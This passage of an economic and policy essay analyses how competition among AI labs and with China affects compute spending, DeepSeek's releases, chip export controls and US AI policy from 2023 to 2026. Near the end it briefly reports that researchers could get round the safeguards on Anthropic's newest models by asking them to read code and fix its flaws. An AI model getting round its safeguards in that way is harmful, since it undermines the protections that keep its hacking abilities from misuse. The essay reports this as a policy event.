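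A final training run produces the model a company releases. The rest of the research budget goes on experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the shares by comparing each company's research spending with the likely cost of training its released models. OpenAI's numbers are less reliable than they look because Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and had to assume that OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over two years.

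If three labs each use 10% of their research compute on final runs, the two extra runs take up less than 7% of their combined research compute. The other 90% is mostly exploration. The wasted share of that exploration could range from almost none, if the labs ran different experiments, to two thirds, if they all ran the same ones. Nobody outside the labs knows how much their experiments overlap.

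Followers can copy what the leaders have found to work, so they should need fewer experiments and have more compute left for final runs. The Chinese developer MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai, also Chinese, doesn't. MiniMax's share for final runs also falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Rivalry also moves chips from research to customers. The share of OpenAI's computing power used for research and training fell from almost three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. Price wars make this worse because customers use more AI when it is cheaper, while companies take in less money for it. DeepSeek's price cuts, for example, set off a round of others in China. Meta has told investors that Muse, its personal agent, takes a great deal of computing power to run and won't be profitable until its costs fall.

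But OpenAI's total compute was growing so fast that its research compute still grew, though more slowly than it would have without the shift. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Given the shares above, its research chips roughly tripled, but they could have grown 4.5-fold at the old share. Under Tadepalli's model of software progress, keeping the old share would have made that progress about 19% faster by the end of 2025. Without the customers, though, OpenAI would have had less money for chips. Serving customers also doesn't always take a growing share of compute. At Anthropic, that share fell from 40% in 2025 to under a third in the first half of 2026.

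The third kind of waste is paying more for the same chips. In 2025 advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production, according to Epoch AI, and companies cannot expand either quickly. FactSet expects spending on processors and servers to double in 2026, partly because memory has become more expensive. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of costlier short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Sometimes companies can't get the capacity even when they have the money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data centres late.

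This part of the argument is right about any single year, but it leaves out where the chips would otherwise have gone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When a frontier lab outbids an advertising business or a smaller developer for chips, frontier research speeds up even though the world's total stays the same. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic had the same effect, because they moved chips from a lab with less compute to one with more. When the frontier labs bid against one another, however, the bidding wastes money.

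### A break-even point

A simple formula gives the amount of extra spending that rivalry must cause to make up for splitting the chips. Suppose that N labs share an amount of compute C equally and share no findings. Each lab's research speed is then

(C / N)^λ

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Each of three labs then moves at 58% of the speed of one lab holding all the chips (the square root of a third), and a project that would take the single lab two years takes about three and a half.

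Rivalry makes up for splitting compute among labs if it leads the industry to buy enough extra chips. With three labs, total compute has to triple to break even, so that each lab has as much as the single developer would have had. The break-even point doesn't depend on λ, which affects only how much speed the labs gain or lose on either side of it.

Real labs differ in size, so the argument depends on the size of the largest. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had. If the labs learned nothing from one another, the race sped up frontier progress only if a single developer would have had less compute than OpenAI did.

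But labs do learn from one another. Let s be the fraction of a rival's research that a lab gets for free. Each lab then has the benefit of its own compute plus s times everyone else's, and total compute must rise by a factor of

N / (1 + s × (N − 1))

For three labs this is 3 with no spillovers, 2 if s is 0.25 and 1.5 if s is 0.5. The table gives each lab's research speed as a percentage of the single developer's, with λ at 0.5:

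| Three labs' total compute, relative to a single developer's | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 58% | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| Twice as much | 82% | 100% | 115% | 129% |
| Three times as much | 100% | 122% | 141% | 158% |

The table counts only chips, which understates the compute rivals would need if they also split a fixed number of researchers. If labour matters as much as in Tadepalli's model of software progress (an exponent of 0.55, against 0.45 for compute), three labs that share nothing would then together need more than eleven times as much compute to match the single developer. With s at 0.5, they would need about 2.5 times as much rather than 1.5.

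The reallocation argument may also understate the benefits of rivalry. Three labs can pursue different ideas, and an executive who wrongly rejects one stops it in only one lab. A single developer could get the same variety by setting up three independent teams, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but companies seldom let their teams ignore the chief executive for long. Rivals therefore probably explore more widely, though whether other labs benefit depends on how the findings spread.

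### What a single developer would have spent

The effect of competition on spending is the gap between actual spending and what a single developer would have spent in the same year. The cloud companies' yearly capital spending will have grown almost fivefold between 2023 and 2026, which exceeds a threshold of three, but this growth doesn't measure that gap. AI became far more useful in those years, so a single developer would have spent more as well.

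Models and evidence from other industries don't narrow down the effect of competition on research spending much. In the patent-race example, rivalry raised two companies' spending well past the break-even point, but in Goettler and Gordon's simulation of Intel and AMD it lowered research spending.

Google before ChatGPT is the closest real example of an AI company without a strong rival. It had a comparable chatbot, its own AI chips and more cash than it had uses for. In 2022 Alphabet invested 34% of its operating cash flow and spent nearly twice as much on buying back its own shares as on equipment. By 2025 it was investing 56% and had cut its buybacks by about a quarter. At the 2022 rate, its capital spending in 2025 would have been $57 billion. It was actually $91 billion, 1.6 times as much. The ratio for AI alone must be higher, since much of the 2022 budget went on search and YouTube.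 But some of the increase is a response to customer demand, and Alphabet would have made it without a rival.

The labs' losses give another rough estimate of how much competition adds to spending. Anthropic expected to spend $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute alone in 2024, with revenue of about $3.7 billion. A single developer that spent only its revenue would have spent roughly half as much as these labs, which also spent investors' money. Investors also fund promising companies that have no competitors, so rivalry doesn't explain the whole gap. But a monopolist might have paid part of its revenue to shareholders, as Alphabet did, which would make the gap larger.

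Twice as much compute therefore seems a reasonable guess for 2023 to 2025, but a weak one, because part of the extra money went to higher prices. The gap may have narrowed since then, at least for Anthropic, whose operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

If rivalry doubled total compute, whether it sped up research would depend on spillovers. With s at 0.25, three rivals would take a year to finish research that a single developer would also finish in a year, or almost 18 months if the number of researchers is fixed. With s at 0.75, they would take 9 to 10.5 months. MIRI's estimate of how quickly developers catch up points towards the higher value, but it describes laggards copying a leader, and a leader has less to learn from the labs behind it.

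## DeepSeek's releases and what rivals did next

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lagging developer that nearly caught up. The Hangzhou company, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in late December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models, and anyone could download them. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost more market value in a day than any company ever had. If a foreign rival can make American labs move faster, the effect should be visible in the months after these releases.

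### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental rate of $2 each.

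This figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of owning a cluster, though many people compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the research behind V3 would have cost about $25–58 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, again without the experiments that led up to it.

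The final run was cheap, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek, 30.84 million on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, so the reported number is believable.

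Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on how fast followers normally catch up. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about an eighth of the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability that Anthropic had released six months earlier, though the figure for Claude is speculative. At MIRI's rate of catch-up, followers would cut the compute needed to match a model four- to eightfold in six months, but at the older estimate of threefold a year, they would cut it by less than half.

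DeepSeek's later releases drew less attention. The company updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3, in a Pro version and a cheaper Flash version. In August it released an updated V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, 2026). V4.1-Flash followed in September, and an October update cut the cost of a typical agent task by about 60% without noticeably improving general reasoning, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017* (2026).

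### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. V3's training cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so investors were reacting more to the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app than to new information. The app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American download chart. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them.

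Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued the opposite, that when AI becomes cheaper people use so much more of it that total demand rises. Nvidia's customers acted as he predicted. On 3 January Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending for its financial year. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years, and on 24 January Meta said it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025. After the crash, Alphabet said on 4 February that it would spend $75 billion, and Amazon said on 6 February that it would spend about $100 billion. None of these companies cut its plans, and by late June Nvidia's shares were at a record high.

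These plans total about $320 billion, and the four companies spent $416 billion in 2025. Such projects take so long to arrange that DeepSeek can hardly have caused the announcements made within 17 days of R1, though it might have contributed to the later increase.

### Which responses were already planned

Sam Altman praised R1 on the day of the crash and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Comparing what companies did next with what they had said before R1 gives a rough idea of how far they brought releases forward.

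| Move | Date in 2025 | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model | 31 January | Yes, for the end of January |
| OpenAI gives free users access to o3-mini | Announced 23 January | Probably not |
| Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash to all developers | 5 February | Yes, for January |
| OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | 6 February | No, by Altman's account |
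| Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January | The model yes, the date probably not |
| Baidu says its chatbot will be free and its next model open | Mid-February | No |
| OpenAI releases an open-weight model, gpt-oss | 5 August | Probably not |

OpenAI and Google launched these two models on schedule or a few days late. The larger model, o3, mattered most for the frontier. OpenAI had planned to release it shortly after o3-mini, but it didn't come out until April, despite Altman's promise. OpenAI did launch a research agent that ran on a version of o3 on 2 February, but the company already had the model.

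Prices and access did change. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for the model it replaced. R1 cost $2.19, and o1, the OpenAI model R1 came closest to matching, cost $60. OpenAI might have chosen the same price without R1, since o3-mini was also cheaper to run than o1, but it had never offered a reasoning model to free users before January.

The clearest response to DeepSeek was OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning. R1 displayed its whole chain of reasoning, while OpenAI had shown only short summaries of o1's. When OpenAI expanded the summaries, Altman gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI still withheld the raw text, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. Google wasn't copying DeepSeek, because its experimental reasoning model had shown its reasoning since December 2024.

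Chinese companies had been in a price war since May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 undercut everyone else, and the 2025 cuts continued it. Alibaba had published open-weight models for over a year, but its release on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday looks hurried. Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for years that closed models were better, changed course completely. In late February Alibaba also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. This probably added more resources to AI development than any other response, though mainly in a country that was behind the frontier.

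### Did the frontier speed up?

Frontier progress sped up four months before R1, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

If R1 had made American labs much faster, the trend in Epoch AI's scores should have bent upwards in 2025. A line that starts at o1-mini, OpenAI's first small reasoning model, and rises 14 points a year reaches about 153 on 18 November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that day, and Epoch AI scores it at 154. A one-month speedup would add 1.2 points, too little to detect when the uncertainty on a single model is several points. A six-month speedup would add seven points, and there's no sign of that. Progress might have slowed without R1,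 but nothing OpenAI or Google did in early 2025 suggests so.

The case is much stronger that DeepSeek made existing abilities cheaper and more widely available. OpenAI's gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, scores 139.6 on the index, about the same as R1, which scores 139.3 and had been available to download for more than six months. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, two days after gpt-oss. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. By then one American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, so the price advantage that had alarmed investors lasted less than nine months.

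### The gap in months

American labs would feel more pressure from China if Chinese models were weeks behind than if they were a year behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates range from weeks to eight months.

| Date | Chinese model | Estimated lag | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1–4 months | Epoch AI's scores, against o1 and o1-mini |
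| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 months | Epoch AI's scores, against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI's tests |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | "A matter of weeks" | Judgment of Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst |
| October 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | An index that tracks gains across releases |

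R1's estimated lag behind American models depends on how it is measured. Its score lies between those of o1-mini, released 130 days earlier, and o1, released 34 days earlier. A Chinese model can be compared with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the line, which puts R1 about two months behind.

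The two estimates for V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that on the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers couldn't have trained on. Its results put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to look better, but its method is harder to manipulate than a company's own choice of tests.

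Kimi K3 caused a second shock in July 2026. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios 2026) reported alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley. Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that the gap with the US had shrunk from between six and eight months to a few weeks (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). A week later, British and American government testers found K3 far behind at cyberattacks, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 may well have been weeks behind American models at writing web pages but many months behind at hacking.

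EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the three-month figure for K3.1 Pro, but also puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on a different index. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026, from any country, four months behind the best closed ones. The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026, though probably to a few months rather than weeks. All these estimates compare public models, and American labs were holding back some of their best.

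### Washington and Beijing

DeepSeek quickly affected US politics. Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day Nvidia's shares fell. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to keep its chip controls strict, and in April the government banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects V3 and R1 to this push for strict controls. But the controls dated from October 2022 and officials had tightened them every year, so DeepSeek mostly strengthened the case for an existing policy.

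Officials also used DeepSeek to support opposite claims. In September 2025, eight months after it was described as a wake-up call, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's results as proof that "American AI dominates".

In Beijing, Premier Li Qiang had invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with experts on the day R1 came out, before the crash made the company famous. Xi Jinping included Liang in a meeting with business leaders four weeks later. By October 2026 the Chinese and American governments were both restricting the spread of Chinese models. According to Huxiu, China had put export controls on models with more than 2 trillion parameters, which affected sales of Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, while an American ban discouraged software companies from building DeepSeek into their products.

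None of this brought advanced AI sooner by itself. A political reaction could if it led governments to pay for more chips or remove obstacles to building data centres, but in 2025 the more direct effect was to make chips scarcer in China.

### What the chip controls did

Liang had said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for DeepSeek, not money. Jack Clark of Anthropic implicitly agreed in May 2025, when he argued that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute.

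By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train at the end of 2024. The main open-weight models that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai released in 2025 took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴, at most about 40% more, while frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took more, perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though that estimate is speculative. Chinese developers more likely kept their models small because they were short of chips than because small models are cheaper to serve.

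Chinese models still kept improving, from V3's 136.5 points to about 145 for the best of them at the end of 2025. Part of the gain came from better algorithms and longer reasoning, and part from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation could weaken the effect of the chip curbs. Even so, the lag, which was one to four months for R1, had grown to about eight months by December 2025.

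Chinese labs also got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and these rented chips were crucial to Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. It requires a licence to supply American chips to a data centre abroad if the centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be well above this limit. The same run would have taken about five months instead of two on 750 of them, and newer models are several times larger.

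Insiders quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects to release major models a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. With a year between releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag behind the frontier would grow by three months if each new model were still as close to the frontier at release as before, and by more if new models started further behind.

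Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026. It is late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule may push it into 2027. Chinese labs' dependence on American models suggests that followers gain a lot from leaders' work, and that a leader can reduce those gains when it wants to.

Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips, but slowly. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it has so far used mostly to run finished models. The hard part is keeping tens of thousands of chips working together when some of them fail. Huxiu doesn't expect the results to be clear before 2028. DeepSeek should be able to afford the attempt, as it was raising at least $12 billion in October, according to *DeepSeek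 Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

The November rule may even help American labs a little. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in under a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. The reallocation argument therefore applies across borders, since the chips stay where they are but their use shifts from labs a few months behind the frontier to labs that may be at it. A wider gap between American and Chinese labs should also reduce the pressure that American labs feel from China, as in Vickers' model of a race with stages. It would not reduce the pressure they put on each other, and in early 2025 DeepSeek barely changed the schedule on which OpenAI and Google were already releasing models.

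## US policy and the race with China, 2023–2026

American officials and companies had cited a race with China for years before DeepSeek became famous, usually to argue for more defence spending or less regulation. The argument shaped federal policy under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but until June 2026 hardly any of that policy limited what American developers could build or release. The federal government could therefore have brought advanced AI sooner mainly by increasing the supply of data centres and chips, or by blocking laws that would have slowed developers.

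### How the race became policy

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman also reportedly told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

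Companies soon used competition with China as an argument against regulation too. In 2018, at a Senate hearing about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, officially recognized the race and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

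The Biden and Trump administrations had different ideas of what winning the race with China meant, so Washington could cite the race both for tightening chip controls and for loosening them. Several of Biden's officials thought that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let the first country to build it dominate the others for good, so they concentrated on denying China advanced chips. Trump's advisers disagree about AGI. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A race to AGI gives a country a reason to train more capable models sooner, while a race for market share is mostly a reason to sell existing models and chips faster. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run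 on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

These were the main steps:

| Date | Step | What it changed for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | They had to report on their largest models |
| January 2025 | Trump's repeal of that order | They no longer had to report |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris | Nothing directly |
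| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Quicker permits for data centres, more government customers |
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Fewer state rules, if the courts agree |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on early government access | They may show models to the government before release |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |

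### Rules that slowed nobody

Biden's order consisted mostly of tasks for federal agencies, and its entry in the AGORA database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as applying mainly to the government. Its main requirement for companies was that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The order gave nobody the power to stop a training run or a release. Few models had reached the 10²⁶ threshold when Trump repealed the order. Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months later, probably took fewer operations to train.

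Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he justified this partly by the danger of giving up the American lead over China. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Sacks soon cited it as proof that Trump had been right, saying the order had "hamstrung" American companies while China's remained free. R1 came too late to have prompted the repeal, and it is hard to see what the order had prevented. Reporting test results takes some staff time, but it uses hardly any chips and doesn't delay training. The repeal probably changed the capability and deployment timelines by less than a week each. But the government lost a source of information about dangerous models, and sixteen months later the White House was setting up a new one.

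In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that building would win the AI future and that worrying about safety would not. The speech had no legal force, but companies could reasonably conclude from it that they need not prepare for federal safety rules. Vance has also warned that if America pauses to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). This is a clear example of race pressure, because the reason for not pausing is what a rival would do in the meantime.

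Opponents of regulation also cited the race with China when arguing against laws that weren't yet in force. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the head of one industry group called "important in the race against China". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

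The race argument failed in the one clear vote on it, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 gave other reasons. If the argument did stop some laws, it saved companies time mostly in releasing models. GovAI found that regulation has delayed dozens of AI releases in Europe and the UK, but nothing suggests that those delays held up training in the United States. A law would slow frontier development only if it delayed training runs or kept a company's own researchers from using a new model.

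### Data centres, chips and contracts

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". It proposed removing federal rules, discouraging state ones, buying more AI for the government (especially the military), exporting American AI systems and approving data centres faster. The same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Faster permits are the part of the plan most likely to have brought advanced AI sooner, because they can increase the computing power available for training.

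If faster permits gave frontier developers 10% more effective compute, they would reach each level of capability 10 to 25 days sooner, depending on whether effective compute grows thirtyfold or fourfold a year. Ten percent is a generous guess for the first year or two. The four largest cloud companies had announced most of their 2025 spending by February 2025, and in 2025 and 2026 developers were also short of memory and advanced chip packaging, which faster permits don't provide. The effect could grow later in the decade if electricity becomes scarcer than chips.

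It is also unclear how much of this gain came from the rivalry with China. Companies competing with one another would have wanted quicker permits anyway, but politicians may have been readier to grant them because of China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules for training data. Politicians of both parties accepted the premise that America had to stay ahead of China. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind everywhere.

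Military contracts did much less to advance frontier AI. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, when the largest cloud companies spent $241 billion on data centres and equipment. The Pentagon's request was less than 1% of that spending, and much of the money went to firms such as Palantir and Scale AI rather than to frontier developers. Military demand matters more for deployment. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

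### The reversal of June 2026

Anthropic showed Claude Mythos Preview to partners in April 2026, and the model's hacking skills gave officials who disliked regulation a security reason to look at models before their public release. In May the White House drafted an order that would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before other outsiders saw it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

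Trump postponed signing the AI executive order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he wanted nothing to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (PBS News, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Anonymous sources cited by Nextgov said that several chief executives couldn't attend that day (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

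The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut the 90 days to 30. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licences.

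Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside partner did, so the shorter, 30-day review could have fit within that time without delaying anything. A 90-day review that began when staff started using the model would have delayed partners' access by about seven weeks, to late May. The concern about China therefore saved a company in Anthropic's position up to seven weeks on release, but no time on developing its next model, because its researchers would have had the current one throughout.

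On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company had told officials that researchers could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

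Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow. As far as the company could tell, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but argued that applying the standard behind the directive to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. Customers got the models back the next day.

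The public lost 19 days of access because of the letter. The letter could also have slowed research, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks. If losing the model cut the company's research output by a tenth during that time, Anthropic lost about a day and a half of progress. It may have regained some of that by using chips that customers had left idle. The letter is the only step in the table that directly hindered people building the next model.

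The legal precedent could matter more than the delay. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model, rather than its code or trained parameters, as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies for more than a decade that using software remotely was not an export. If it applied the new interpretation to every lab, any of them could suddenly lose the work of foreign researchers, which would slow frontier AI development.

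By the end of June, critics were using the race argument against these controls. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few approved organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, both concluded that the system was voluntary only in name. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not find a published version in mid-October. Developers that can't read the rules have to guess how long a release will take, and may hold models back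 longer than the rules require.

### Is it a race?

The Action Plan argues for racing because the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more detailed case, arguing that transformative AI may exist by 2028 and that China's Communist Party could use it to automate repression and strengthen its army. Had a Chinese lab built Mythos first, for example, the Chinese state could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months.

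Anthropic would gain commercially from such policies, but it also warns that in a close race companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Part of its reason for wanting a long lead is to remove that pressure. The policies work by slowing China. American labs would still have to decide to use the extra time for caution, and they would still be racing one another.

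Anthropic also says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Arbel and Tokson agree, but they conclude that the United States should stop racing. They think AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up speeds up its rivals too. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right, American haste brings advanced AI sooner in both countries and gives the United States only a short lead.

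Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips, because the know-how lies in factories and is hard to copy. Anthropic's proposals are meant to make AI similarly hard to copy, so this disagreement depends largely on whether governments can stop the leaks. Arbel and Tokson also expect ordinary commercial competition to continue without a race against China. They think dropping the race would leave more room for testing and regulation without delaying advanced AI by much.

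### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

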